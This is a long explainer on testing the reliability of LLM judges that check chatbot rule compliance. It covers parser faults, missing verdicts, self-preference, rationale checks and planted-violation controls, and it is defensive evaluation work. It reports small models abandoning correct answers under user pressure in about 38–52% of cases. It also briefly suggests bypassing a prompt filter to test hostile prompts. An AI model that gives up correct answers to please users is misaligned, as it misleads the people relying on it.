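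Self-preference alone would rarely produce a perfect score. Suppose a chatbot breaks the rule in 10% of its responses. An unrelated judge catches 60% of the violations. A related judge has a ratio of 1.5, so it catches 40%. Neither judge fails compliant responses. The unrelated judge would pass 100 responses in a row 0.2% of the time, and the related judge would do so 1.7% of the time. Self-preference of this size makes 100 passes more likely, but the team should still look for another cause.

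### Fails that the software records as passes

Sometimes the judge returns the right verdict but the software misreads it. Aamir and Bin Adil's parser read "INCORRECT" as "CORRECT", a mistake that is easy to repeat because English often forms an unfavourable label by adding a prefix to the favourable one, as in "valid" and "invalid", "safe" and "unsafe", or "compliant" and "non-compliant". A parser that only checks whether the output contains the shorter word will therefore record fails as passes.

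Aamir and Bin Adil repaired their parser by matching whole words and looking for "INCORRECT" first. Whole-word matching would not be enough for "non-compliant", because most search tools treat a hyphen as the end of a word and will still find "compliant". Labels such as PASS and FAIL are safer because neither contains the other. Because the researchers had saved the conversations before grading them, they could repeat about 1,000 judge calls per model in a few minutes without generating new answers.

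Some passes may also come from software that records a missing or unusable verdict as a pass. In Jain and colleagues' study, about 9.7% of verdicts were missing at first, often because the judge's structured output lacked a field or referred to feedback that did not match the original. They reduced this to 3.5% by matching text more flexibly and accepting variants such as "incorrect" for "invalid". At the initial rate, if software recorded every missing verdict as a pass, about ten of every 100 recorded verdicts would be passes the judge never gave.

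Verdicts may go missing more often for violations than for compliant responses. A judge that fails a response often quotes the offending sentence, and a stray quotation mark can make the structured output unreadable. A judge might also refuse to process a response that contains dangerous instructions, and then the worst violations would get no verdict. Either problem could remove failing verdicts from the results even if the software handled every readable verdict correctly.

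"Not applicable" verdicts can also make a perfect score look more reliable than it is. Suppose a conditional rule applies to only 40 of 100 responses, and the judge passes all 40. The team will report 100% compliance whether it drops the other 60 or counts them as passes. But with only 40 relevant observations, the 95% upper bound on the fail rate is 7.2%, compared with 3% for 100. If one of the 40 had failed, the team would report 97.5% compliance if it dropped the other 60 and 99% if it counted them as passes.

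Farinas and colleagues show how to report such cases openly. A filter blocked four hostile prompts before their assistant searched for any policy, so there were no passages to check those replies against. They therefore reported how well replies matched the passages for only the other 39 questions, and correctness for all 43.

### Requests that give no occasion to break the rule

A perfect score can be accurate for the requests tested and still be a poor guide to how the chatbot handles others. In the exam-policy study, human raters scored whether the assistant stayed within its source documents. It got full marks on all ten questions about postponing exams, but averaged only 0.867 out of 2 on five questions about scheduling. A team that had tested only the postponement questions would have reported a perfect score, and careful human checking would have confirmed it.

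The filter blocked all four hostile prompts in that study, so they tested the filter but didn't show how the language model itself would have replied. A team that wants to know whether its model resists such prompts has to bypass the filter or find prompts that the filter misses.

Some violations occur only after several messages. When a simulated user challenged a correct answer, the two small models that Aamir and Bin Adil tested switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases. A test of the rule "Do not abandon a correct answer under pressure" that stopped after the first answer would have found no violations.

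The effect of each kind of pressure also depended on the model. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 49.7% of the Qwen model's correct answers to wrong ones, while an emotional appeal changed 37.7%. For the Llama model, the plain question changed 37.8% and the emotional appeal 52.4%. Requests that get one chatbot to break a rule may therefore be much less effective on another, and a team that reuses an old test set on a new model could mistake a drop in violations for better compliance.

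### Whether stronger judges have solved the problem

Stronger judges make fewer lenient mistakes, but results from 2026 show that they still make them. In Sun and colleagues' study, the most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, caught 88.9% of failed runs and accepted 91.1% of successful ones. Among the strongest judges, lenient mistakes still outnumbered strict ones by about two to one. On the hard runs, Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 89.7% to 69.7%. Marking every hard run as a failure would have been about as accurate, because 70% of them were failures. More time to reason helped the weaker judges by a few points but barely helped the strongest.

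Some faults of older judges have nearly disappeared, such as changing a verdict when the two answers swap places. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested two judges from 2024 and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge chose the better of two answers, then chose again with their order swapped. The swap changed 37 and 21 in every 100 verdicts for the two older judges, and at most 6 for the newer ones. These figures exclude the changes that occurred when the same prompt was simply repeated.

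However, the newer judges were no less sensitive to emotional tone or invented citations, which shows that a newer model can lose one bias and keep another. Adding a fake citation to the better answer often led them to reject it. Some of the citations were implausible, so rejecting those answers may have been reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues tested only comparisons between two answers, so their results cannot give a catch rate for a judge that passes or fails one response at a time.

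An LLM judge can do well on a well-defined task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement between a judge and physicians who classified answers to patients' questions about surgery. The judge used the same categories as the physicians and was no more or less favourable overall. Williams and colleagues suggest that the scoring guide may also explain why their results were much worse than those of HealthBench, an earlier medical evaluation from OpenAI. HealthBench uses specific requirements written for each conversation, while their study applied 11 broad criteria to every answer.

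Some judges err towards failing. In the Rwandan study, GPT-5's odds of giving a higher rating were about a third of the clinicians', and the strictest judge in *OSReward* wrongly failed 27% of successful runs. The largest error by a single judge in Jain and colleagues' study was also on the strict side. That judge estimated that 75.2% of one model's feedback was valid, while human experts had found 92.8%. The direction of error can also change with the task. GPT-5 was harsh overall in the Rwandan study, but its error rates on successful and failed computer-agent runs were nearly equal.

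A strict judge should rarely pass every response, even if all of them comply. Claude Haiku wrongly failed 19.1% of compliant responses on the computer-agent runs. At that rate, assuming independent errors, a judge would pass 100 compliant responses in a row less than once in a billion attempts. This error rate could be far lower on a simple rule. But if a team knows that its judge is strict on similar material and still gets 100 passes, it should suspect a software fault before concluding that the chatbot complied every time.

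### Telling the causes apart

The team can begin by reading the judge's raw outputs and the exact prompts that produced them, which requires no new runs if it saved them. It then needs a few responses that certainly break the rule. The table lists the observation that would point to each cause.

| Cause | Observation |
|---|---|
| Software | The raw output contains a fail, an error or no verdict, but the recorded verdict is a pass. |
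| Missing evidence | The raw output is a pass, the prompt lacks text that would settle the question, and adding that text produces a fail. |
| High threshold | The judge passes violations with all the evidence in the prompt, but gives them lower scores than compliant responses. |
| Poor discrimination | The judge passes violations with all the evidence in the prompt, and scores them no lower than compliant responses. |
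| Self-preference | The judge passes violations written by its own family but fails comparable ones written by other models. |
| Untempting requests | The judge fails known violations, but few of the requests give the chatbot any reason to break the rule. |

A judge may pass everything because its threshold for failing a response is too high, or because it distinguishes poorly between violations and compliant responses. To find out which, the team has to ask for a finer score than pass or fail, such as 0 to 10 for how likely a violation is. If the scores separate violations from compliant responses, the team can choose a lower threshold for failing; otherwise, it needs a clearer rule or a different judge. Sun and colleagues saw signs of misplaced thresholds when they asked judges to grade the quality of successful runs. The judges were better at ranking the runs than at assigning each one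 to the right level.

A judge can pass everything for several reasons at once. A parser that turns every fail into a pass would hide a lenient judge, so the team should repeat the test with known violations after each repair. If the judge then fails those violations, and the chatbot still gets 100 passes on requests that invite medical advice, the most likely remaining explanation is that the chatbot usually follows the rule.

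## What written reasons add to a verdict

The medical-advice team kept only the words "pass" and "fail". Its raw outputs can show whether the parser misread a verdict, but not why the judge gave it. With a written rationale, a reader can check the judge's reasons against the rule and the response. Writing the rationale before the verdict can also change the verdict, making it more or less accurate.

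### What a reader can check

Suppose the judge wrongly passes the packing list with the ibuprofen dose. It could return any of these outputs.

| Judge's output | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| "Pass." | Read the whole response and form a separate opinion. |
| "Pass. The response is helpful and contains no inappropriate medical advice." | The same, because this sentence would fit any packing list. |
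| "Pass. The rule prohibits medical advice that the user did not ask for. The closest sentence is 'Take 400 mg of ibuprofen each morning so your knees don't swell', which is a packing tip." | Find the quotation in the response, compare the stated rule with the real one, and see that a daily dose is not a packing tip. |

In the last output, the judge is just as wrong as in the others, but a reader can find the mistake in seconds.

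Other mistakes would point to other faults. If the judge writes that the dose is "accurate and safe", it has applied a rule about accuracy instead of the rule about unrequested advice. If it discusses the boots and the rain jacket but not the ibuprofen, it may have overlooked the last sentence, or the software may have cut that sentence off. If it quotes "pack ibuprofen in case of pain", a text search will show that those words aren't in the response. If it describes a violation but the recorded verdict is a pass, either the judge contradicted itself or the parser misread the output.

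*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) studied judges that decide whether programs meet their requirements, and measured contradictions between verdicts and rationales separately. GPT-4o read each verdict with its rationale and classified the pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear, with instructions to ignore whether the program was correct. A team worried about leniency would look especially for passes whose rationales describe a violation.

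When a rule prohibits something, a pass is harder to justify than a fail. A judge can support a fail by quoting the offending sentence, but no single quotation can show that the whole response complies. The best it can do is quote the sentence that comes closest to breaking the rule and explain why it is allowed, so the prompt should include this instruction. When a rule requires something, such as a disclaimer, a pass is the easier verdict to support with a quotation.

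Vague rationales are common enough that researchers have written criteria for rejecting them. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), which studies judges that choose the better of two answers, counts a rationale only if it identifies a specific, substantive difference between the answers. Calling an answer "more accurate" or "more complete" is not enough, nor is commenting on its formatting. For pass-or-fail verdicts, a similar test is whether the rationale would fit a different response equally well.

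### Reasons before and after the verdict

A language model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so a judge's written reasons can change its verdict only if they come first. If a prompt for structured output asks for "verdict" and then "reason", the reasons can only justify a verdict already given. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they write their visible answer, can still deliberate before giving a verdict in this format, but the rationale that follows may not match their earlier reasoning.

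*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows reasoning changing a judge's verdict. The researchers interrupted a judge after each piece of its reasoning and measured the probability that it would call a text unsafe if it had to answer then. For one harmless text, the probability rose from 9% to 99%. It rose similarly, on average, across the harmless texts that several judges wrongly flagged. Some rise was inevitable because the researchers had selected texts that the judges ended up misjudging, but the probabilities climbed to near certainty.

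Putting the reasons first doesn't guarantee that they determine the verdict. A model may be strongly inclined to pass a response from the start and write reasons that fit. The medical-advice team also can't recover its missing reasons by showing the judge an old verdict and asking for an explanation, because the model would read the response again and write a plausible defence of the verdict in its prompt.

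### Whether reasoning makes judges more accurate

Experiments disagree about how much written reasons add to a verdict, partly because they used different tasks and read the verdicts in different ways. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the most favourable results. It tested three small Qwen 3 models, with reasoning switched on and off, on choosing the better of two answers in RewardBench, a standard test for judges. Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy by about 10 points, with most of the gain on difficult conversations (from 60.1% to 78.8%) and on mathematics and coding (from 77.1% to 96.1%).

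But on safety questions, reasoning raised that model's accuracy only from 84.2% to 87.7%, while a detailed scoring guide without reasoning raised it to 95.3%. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that the guide helped more because safety judgements depend on following a specific policy. Judgements of rule compliance do too, so a team may gain more from writing a clearer rule than from asking the judge to reason. The smallest model was worse than chance on the safety questions with either method.

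In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also compared Qwen 3 models with and without reasoning, on three collections of paired answers. The gains were again largest in mathematics and coding. They were small on safety and factual knowledge, and reasoning sometimes made the judges worse. In the individual cases Zhang and colleagues read, reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something step by step, but hurt when the judge started to consider matters outside the question. A judge that did this with the medical-advice rule might notice the ibuprofen dose and then excuse it because the advice is kind and medically sound.

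Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning can raise accuracy but lower the catch rate when false fails must be rare. With reasoning, a Llama model they trained to recognise unsafe text caught 76.9% of unsafe texts at its normal threshold but wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe ones. When they raised the threshold until the model flagged at most 1% of safe texts, its catch rate fell to 13.8%, compared with 40.0% for the same kind of model without reasoning. Reasoning had pushed most probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the model was as confident in many of its mistakes as in its correct verdicts. The gap narrowed when more false fails were acceptable, and another model did much better with reasoning on one set of COVID-19 questions.

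A team that wants a finer score from its judge, to find out whether the threshold is too high, can ask the model to write out a confidence score or use the probabilities it assigns to the verdict words. Chegini and colleagues compared written scores from 0 to 100 with the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". With false fails limited to 1% and no reasoning, the average catch rate was 10.0% for the written scores and 30.6% for the word probabilities. With reasoning, the rates were 15.5% and 16.8%. The written scores separated the texts poorly because the model used only a few distinct values. Word probabilities are probably the better choice where a provider makes them available.

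*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested judges that scored answers from 1 to 9. Software can record the most likely score or average the scores, weighted by their probabilities. When it used the weighted average, judges were less accurate in 30 of 40 comparisons if they wrote a brief explanation first, because doing so concentrated almost all the probability on one score. Explanations lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 72.7% for a small Llama model scoring one answer at a time, but only from 88.0% to 87.4% for GPT-4o. When software used only the most likely score, GPT-4o was slightly more accurate with an explanation. Explanations also usually helped when judges chose directly between two answers.

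Two other papers report smaller tests. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), which needed a judge to score hundreds of thousands of short texts, found that the judge agreed with people more when it gave the score before the explanation. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured consistency instead of accuracy. Removing the explanation generally made judges less consistent on easy comparisons. On hard ones, weaker models often became much less consistent, while a few of the strongest were unaffected or improved slightly.

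Most of these experiments used small or older models, and many had the model choose between two answers, so they don't show whether a current judge will catch more rule violations if it gives reasons. The medical-advice team should still ask for reasons, because it can check them, and should measure their effect on accuracy separately.

### The same verdict for different reasons

*The Stability Trap* (Shergadwala, 2026) tested whether judges give the same reasons when they score the same response repeatedly. The study imitated two human-resources applications. One wrote performance reviews from notes about an employee, and the other wrote "career vision statements" from an employee's history and goals. Four models each wrote a response for 80 invented employee profiles, producing 320 outputs.

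The same four models then judged all the outputs. They were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Llama 3.1 405B and a small 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, all older than the strongest judges of 2026. Each judge scored every output 90 times at temperature zero, which should minimize random variation. It answered "yes" or "no" to a list of questions about the application's rules and briefly justified each answer. Some questions had checkable answers, such as whether a review was within 200 words, and others concerned tone or style.

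The verdicts hardly varied. Average agreement between runs was at least 99.3% for both kinds of question in both applications, before any correction for chance agreement. To measure whether the reasons varied too, Shergadwala calculated "reasoning stability" as follows:

1. A program reduces each justification to its core. For a word limit this is the number of words that the judge claims to have counted. For a rule about including particular text it is the text that the judge quotes, and for most other rules it is the wording that remains after the program removes punctuation and common words.
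2. A small language model converts each core into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering program groups the cores that are nearly identical. The grouping is strict enough to separate "155" from "156".
3. The size of the largest group, as a percentage of all runs, is the reasoning stability:

$$R = \frac{|C_{\text{dominant}}|}{N} \times 100$$

Here $N$ is the number of runs and $|C_{\text{dominant}}|$ is the number of justifications in the largest group. If a judge scores a review 90 times and its most common claim, "185 words", occurs 18 times, $R$ is 20%. Shergadwala calculated $R$ separately for each judge, output and question, then averaged the results. The table gives some of these averages.

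| Rule | Application | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|---|
| Contains no more than 200 words | Performance review | 19.4% |
| Stays within the word limit | Career statement | 29.8% |
| Feels action-oriented | Career statement | 35.2% |
| Avoids absolute terms such as "always" | Performance review | 46.5% |
| Has a punchy slogan as its headline | Career statement | 83.3% |
| Contains at least two of the listed skills | Career statement | 92.3% |
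| Contains at least two of the listed project examples | Performance review | 95.9% |

The judges were very consistent when they had to find named items, but on the word limits they kept reaching the same verdict while giving different counts. A text has only one correct word count, so on average at most about 19% of the justifications for the 200-word rule can have given it, assuming the program extracted and grouped the numbers properly. The verdicts may still have been right, because counts of 185 words in one run and 192 in the next are both within the limit, though errors of that size would matter for a review of 198 words. Shergadwala recommends leaving such counts to code.

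Low stability is less worrying for a rule about style. One run might cite "transform" as evidence of action-oriented writing and another might cite "lead", and both could be good evidence. The measure also depends on the number of runs. With five runs, stability for the 200-word limit was 33.4%, partly because a single justification already makes up 20% of the total.

Shergadwala acknowledges that reasoning stability measures whether a judge repeats itself, not whether it is correct. A judge that misquoted the same sentence 90 times would get a perfect score. The study did not compare the verdicts with correct answers, even for the word limits, which code could have checked.

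Shergadwala asks whether the judges were evaluating the rules or inventing justifications for a default "yes". A default "yes" would explain an all-pass result, but the study did not test for one. The judge's prompt listed the justification before the answer, so a judge that followed that order stated its word count before its verdict. The study also left out conditional rules, so its figures may not apply to a rule like the one about unrequested medical advice.

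### Reasons that follow irrelevant cues

A more direct test of whether reasons reflect the evidence is to change something irrelevant and see whether the reasons change too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) did this in *Faithful or Fabricated?* with five small open models that compared pairs of summaries. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so a judge had little reason to prefer either.

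The researchers varied only the labels that identified each summary as the work of a language model or an older kind of program. They used five conditions: no labels, true labels, swapped labels, an impressive but meaningless badge, and swapped labels corrected after the judge gave its verdict.

The study also compared three prompts. The ordinary prompt asked for a verdict and a short explanation. A second prompt added criteria such as accuracy and completeness. The third, called Proof-Before-Preference, made the judge write notes on each criterion with supporting quotations. The judge could not edit these notes and had to base its scores and verdict on them alone.

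After the researchers corrected the swapped labels, the judges changed 76–85% of their verdicts with the first two prompts and 5–22% with Proof-Before-Preference. The summaries had not changed, so the judges were responding to the labels. Ties may explain part of the difference between the prompts, because a judge that has declared a tie has no preference to reverse. With labels hidden, judges declared 82–94% of the pairs equal when using Proof-Before-Preference and almost none when using the ordinary prompt.

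The judges' explanations changed even when their verdicts stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change of 0.75–0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. That is implausibly large, because two unrelated texts would score around 0.5 on their formula. The same measure gave only 0.13–0.18 for the ordinary prompt in their tests of writing style. The judges probably did rewrite their reasons somewhat, but how much is uncertain.

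In the style tests, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or made its tone more confident. With the ordinary prompt, 30–67% of explanations echoed the added cue, for example by praising padding as detail. Listing criteria in the prompt did not help (48–70%), but Proof-Before-Preference reduced the share to 15–26%. The criteria prompt's output format put the verdict before the explanation, so its poor result isn't clear evidence against reasoning first.

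Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and tested only summaries, so Proof-Before-Preference may work less well for rule compliance, but it is easy to try. The medical-advice team could have its judge list every sentence that mentions a drug, symptom or treatment, save the list, and then decide in a second call whether the user had asked for each item. If the first call misses the ibuprofen sentence, the second cannot catch it, but the saved list will show the omission.

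### Convincing reasons for wrong verdicts

A rationale can match its verdict even when both are wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, annotators read 390 rationales in English, Norwegian and Urdu and inferred which verdict each one supported. When the judge's verdict was wrong, they inferred the same verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from 2%. For most of the rest, they could not tell. If missed violations follow the same pattern, a reader who checks only whether the rationale and verdict agree will suspect an error in one or two of every ten missed violations.

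Judges can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Models can match people's decisions without sharing their reasons, and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) reports that even the strongest models it tested had less than 40% consistency with human rationales. A judge that correctly passes a harmless packing list because it ends with a disclaimer would also pass the ibuprofen list if that list ended with one.

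A rationale can prove that a verdict lacks support, for instance when the quotation it depends on does not exist. It cannot prove that the verdict is correct, because the judge may have left out a sentence that would change the verdict. It also cannot prove that the stated reasons produced the verdict.

### Auditing a sample of rationales

If the medical-advice team scores its 100 responses again with reasons and gets 100 passes, one person can audit a sample in an afternoon:

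1. Choose 30 responses at random. Add any that look risky, such as replies to users who mentioned an injury, but count those separately.
2. Read each request and response before the rationale, and mark the sentence that comes closest to breaking the rule.
3. Use code to search the response for every quotation in the rationale, ignoring differences in spacing and quotation marks.
4. Compare the rule that the judge applied with the real one, including conditions such as "that the user did not ask for".
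5. Check whether the judge dealt with the marked sentence. Record the rationale as vague if it would fit another response equally well.
6. Hide the verdict, decide whether the reason supports a pass, a fail or neither, and compare the answer with the recorded verdict.

The team should handle these faults differently. If a reason supports a fail but the recorded verdict is a pass, the team should check the parser first. If the judge quotes text that isn't in the response, it may have invented the quotation, or the software may have sent it a different text. If the judge repeatedly ignores the marked sentences, or writes nearly the same rationale for every response, the team has good reason to suspect it would pass a violation too.

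If none of the 30 random rationales has a fault, the rule of three puts the rate of faulty rationales below about 10%. This does not bound the violation rate, because a rationale can pass every check and still support a wrong verdict. The team could use another language model for step 6, but it may be less reliable than a person. In *PRIMEAPE*, when the judge's verdict was wrong, an automatic classifier inferred that verdict from only 70% of the rationales, compared with 87% for the annotators.

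## Testing the judge with known violations

The quickest way to find out whether a judge ever fails anything is to give it a negative control, such as the packing list with the ibuprofen dose. The control is called negative because a working judge must fail it.

Calling a known violation a "negative control" can mislead. A laboratory that tests blood for a virus calls a sample known to contain the virus a positive control, so a team looking for violations might expect a known violation to be called the same. Published papers use the terms both ways. In *TriggerBench* (2026), which tests whether models remember to act on earlier instructions, negative controls are scenarios in which the model should do nothing. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) uses "positive control" for pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A team should therefore describe the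 items in its write-up, for example "The judge failed 20 of 20 responses containing an unrequested drug dose."

If the judge marks even one known violation as a fail, using the same prompt and parser as for the real responses, then it doesn't always return "pass". But a single fail is weak evidence of how many violations the judge misses.

### Why the test needs compliant responses too

A judge that marks every response as a violation will catch every negative control, so the team also needs compliant controls, which are responses known to obey the rule.

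Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, shows that a catch rate can be misleading unless the judge is also tested on correct cases. AI agents had carried out tasks in a simulated hospital record system, such as ordering potassium for a patient with a low level. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, such as a dose ten times too high. Six open models then judged every run separately. When they received only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged about half of the faulty runs but also 56% of the correct ones, so their catch rate was not evidence that they could find errors.

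To separate detection from indiscriminate flagging, Ghafouri compared each faulty copy with its original:

$$\Delta = \frac{b_{10} - b_{01}}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of pairs, $b_{10}$ counts those where the judge flagged only the faulty copy, and $b_{01}$ counts those where it flagged only the original. $\Delta$ is the catch rate minus the false-fail rate, a difference known as Youden's J, measured on matched pairs. When the judges received only the final answer, $\Delta$ was −0.01 for errors that left that answer unchanged. When they received the full record of each run and were told to check every step, $\Delta$ over all errors was 0.75.

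False fails matter most when violations are rare. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be correct.

The most useful compliant control is the same response before someone added the violation, because the two versions differ in little else. The team should also include harmless edits, in case the judge reacts to any added sentence. For example, "Pack a spare pair of socks each morning so your feet stay dry" is similar in form to the ibuprofen sentence but contains no medical advice. A harder compliant control keeps the ibuprofen sentence but changes the request so that the user asks what to take for sore knees. If the judge marks this version as a violation, it is not applying the words "that the user did not ask for".

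### Ways to build a violation

The most direct method is to edit a compliant response so that it breaks one rule. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, an early example from 2024, used GPT-4 Turbo to write the edits. For each kind of error, the researchers read a quarter of the results and refined the instructions until they were satisfied. The paper also includes edits that should leave the score unchanged, which serve as compliant controls.

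Adding a violation is usually easier than creating one by deletion. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each a correct note and a copy with one error. They tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and a panel of models rejected 55 of the results, mostly because the fact survived elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. A team that deletes a required disclaimer from the end of a response could likewise overlook another one in the opening paragraph, in which case the judge would be right to pass the response.

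Another method is to have a system follow a corrupted rule. The team could instruct its chatbot to add a health tip to every answer, then have the judge score the answers against the original rule. The violations will be in the chatbot's own style and fit the conversation, but someone must check that the chatbot followed the instruction. *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a large scale.

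The team can also pair an unchanged response with a rule it plainly breaks. For example, a packing list that includes boots violates "The response must not mention footwear". This takes almost no work and tests whether the judge applies the rule in its prompt, but not whether it recognises medical advice. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a version of this test on 1,000 medical conversations. The researchers kept each response fixed and had a small model reverse the meaning of the scoring criterion, so the verdict should have reversed too. It reversed for only 16.8% of responses written by Gemma and 32.2% of those written by LLaMA. The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand but give no error rate, so faulty reversals may explain some of this result.

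Reversed rules can also reveal the correct label. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) reports that in one of its test sets, whether a rule was positive or negative was enough to predict the label. If every "must not" rule comes with a violation, a judge can label those cases correctly without reading the responses. The team should test each version of a rule on some responses that obey it and some that break it.

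The crudest controls are empty or irrelevant answers. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) replaced students' answers to science questions with fixed strings such as "Solution" or "I don't know". Their judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, rejected more than 90% of these and of other strings that told it to award a good grade. In some of the remaining cases, it ignored the word "solution" and reconstructed a correct answer from the reference answer in its prompt. On real answers, the same judge agreed with the correct-or-incorrect labels only 76% of the time, so rejecting empty answers is weak evidence that a judge will grade ordinary ones correctly.

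Such controls also suit only some rules. "I don't know" violates a rule that requires an explanation but complies with a rule against medical advice. Blank text can cause other problems. Usami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of identical answers and allowed it to declare a tie. It declared a tie for all 40 pairs that contained text, but for none of the 80 pairs that were empty or contained only spaces.

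Someone should read every control, whichever method the team uses. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a test set in which a limit on output length had cut off some of the generated answers. The usual statistical checks missed this, and the researchers found it only by reading the raw items.

### Hiding the controls and grading their difficulty

The prompt can reveal that a response is a control, even if the judge scores one response per call and cannot compare it with others. It might contain a label such as "control_07", lack the earlier conversation, or present a response in a noticeably different style. Controls should have the same format and context as real responses and go through the same software. If the judge scores several responses per call, the team should also put the controls in random positions. In either case, the team must keep a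 separate list of the controls and exclude them when calculating the chatbot's compliance score.

The list should record the expected verdict and the reason for it. *MAWILE* (2026), a tool for testing judges, requires similar information for every kind of edit: where it applies, how the verdict should change, and how to check the edited item. The reason matters because a judge can mark a control as failing without noticing the planted violation. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), seven models reviewed texts that relied on clauses no longer in force. The catch rate was 19 to 74 percentage points higher when any reason was accepted than when the model had to give the right one. If the medical-advice judge fails the ibuprofen list for omitting a map, the team should count that as a miss.

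A judge can also detect an error and still pass the run. Ghafouri read 40 explanations from judges that had called a faulty run safe, and in nine of them the judge wrote that a reported value contradicted the patient's record.

Controls should range from obvious to difficult. For the medical-advice rule, the team could add these sentences to otherwise harmless packing lists.

| Control | Added sentence |
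|---|---|
| Explicit dose | "Take 400 mg of ibuprofen each morning so your knees don't swell." |
| Indirect suggestion | "Many hikers find an anti-inflammatory helpful on the descent." |
| Disclaimer first | "I'm not a doctor, but ibuprofen usually keeps the swelling down." |
| No drug name | "If your knees ache, ice them for twenty minutes and keep them raised." |

Usami and colleagues built a similar scale by writing answers that met zero to five of a task's requirements. When one answer met five more requirements than the other, all three judges they tested chose it every time. When the answers differed by one requirement, the judges chose the better one 61%, 94% and 100% of the time. A test with only the easiest pairs would have shown no difference between the judges.

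A grader can catch most violations and still miss every violation of one kind. The original grading program for Ghafouri's hospital tasks caught 91% of the planted errors but none of the 38 in which the agent had skipped a required laboratory check. Among the language models, MedGemma 27B missed four of nine tenfold overdoses despite its medical training, while the other five models missed none.

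Fox and colleagues found a particularly large gap between detecting added and missing information. Their judges compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. Across eight prompt designs, the judges scored a note with added or altered content below the correct version in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. They scored notes with missing facts below the correct version in only 50–63% of pairs, where 50% is chance. With one prompt that explicitly asked about missing information, the judges flagged 40% of the incomplete notes but also 32% of the complete ones. Catching planted drug doses is therefore poor evidence that a judge can spot a missing disclaimer. A disclaimer may be easier to check for than a clinical fact because the rule names what to look for, and the judges improved when they checked for one named fact at a time.

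### Planted violations in customer-service dialogues

CompliBench is the closest published test to the medical-advice team's problem. It consists of 318 simulated customer-service dialogues: 85 with an airline, 111 with a healthcare provider and 122 with an insurer. The average dialogue has 16.6 turns and 3.7 planted violations. The judge receives the dialogue and the company's guidelines. For each of the agent's messages, it must identify which guideline applies and whether the message breaks it.

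Yang and colleagues started from real companies' guidelines and had a language model write more of them. They then created the violations in several steps:

1. A language model rewrites a guideline so that following the new version breaks the original. The change must be visible in the text. "Offer only 2 options" would not do as a corrupted form of "offer at most 3 options", because it still satisfies the original.
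2. A model playing the agent answers a customer under the rewritten guideline. One judge checks that the agent's behaviour has really changed, and a second looks for a violation of the original guideline.
3. The researchers keep the rewritten guideline only if the first judge confirms the change and the second misses the violation. Otherwise a model revises it, for up to three rounds.
4. In each new dialogue, rewritten versions replace 30% of the guidelines for the customer's task and, half the time, one conditional guideline. A simulated customer steers the conversation towards them.
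5. For every turn, a model selects the guideline that applies and the agent follows it. If that guideline is a rewritten one, the turn's label is "violation".

The labels therefore come from how the researchers built each dialogue, without a person reading every turn. Several models also checked whether the agent had followed its selected guideline, and a human expert agreed with this check on 95 of 100 sampled turns.

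The benchmark has three metrics. Violation detection accuracy, or the catch rate, is the share of violating turns that the judge flags, even if it names the wrong guideline. Strict guideline accuracy is the share of compliant turns for which the judge names the right guideline and finds no violation. Conversation-level accuracy is the share of dialogues in which the judge gets both the guideline and the verdict right on every turn. The table gives the lowest and highest results across the three domains.

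| Judge | Violating turns caught | Compliant turns fully correct | Dialogues fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91–95% | 88–92% | 49–57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82–90% | 78–87% | 21–39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 82–86% | 86–90% | 34–42% |
| GPT-5 | 78–84% | 92–93% | 28–47% |
| GPT-4o | 51–57% | 83–90% | 11–18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15–27% | 51–57% | 0–3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26–32% | 44–49% | 1–2% |
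| Qwen3-8B, trained on CompliBench data | 87–89% | 87–89% | 39–51% |

The numbers in the last column are low partly because a single mistake makes the whole dialogue count as wrong. A judge that was right on 95% of turns, with independent errors, would get only about 43% of 16.6-turn dialogues completely right. The trained Qwen model shows how much a small judge can improve with examples, although its training dialogues were made by the same process as the test dialogues.

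Yang and colleagues also tested reward models, which score responses by how much people would probably prefer them. One, a small InternLM2 model, caught 90–96% of violations, about as many as Gemini 3 Pro, but passed only 14–25% of compliant turns. If the test had included only known violations, the two models would have looked about equally good.

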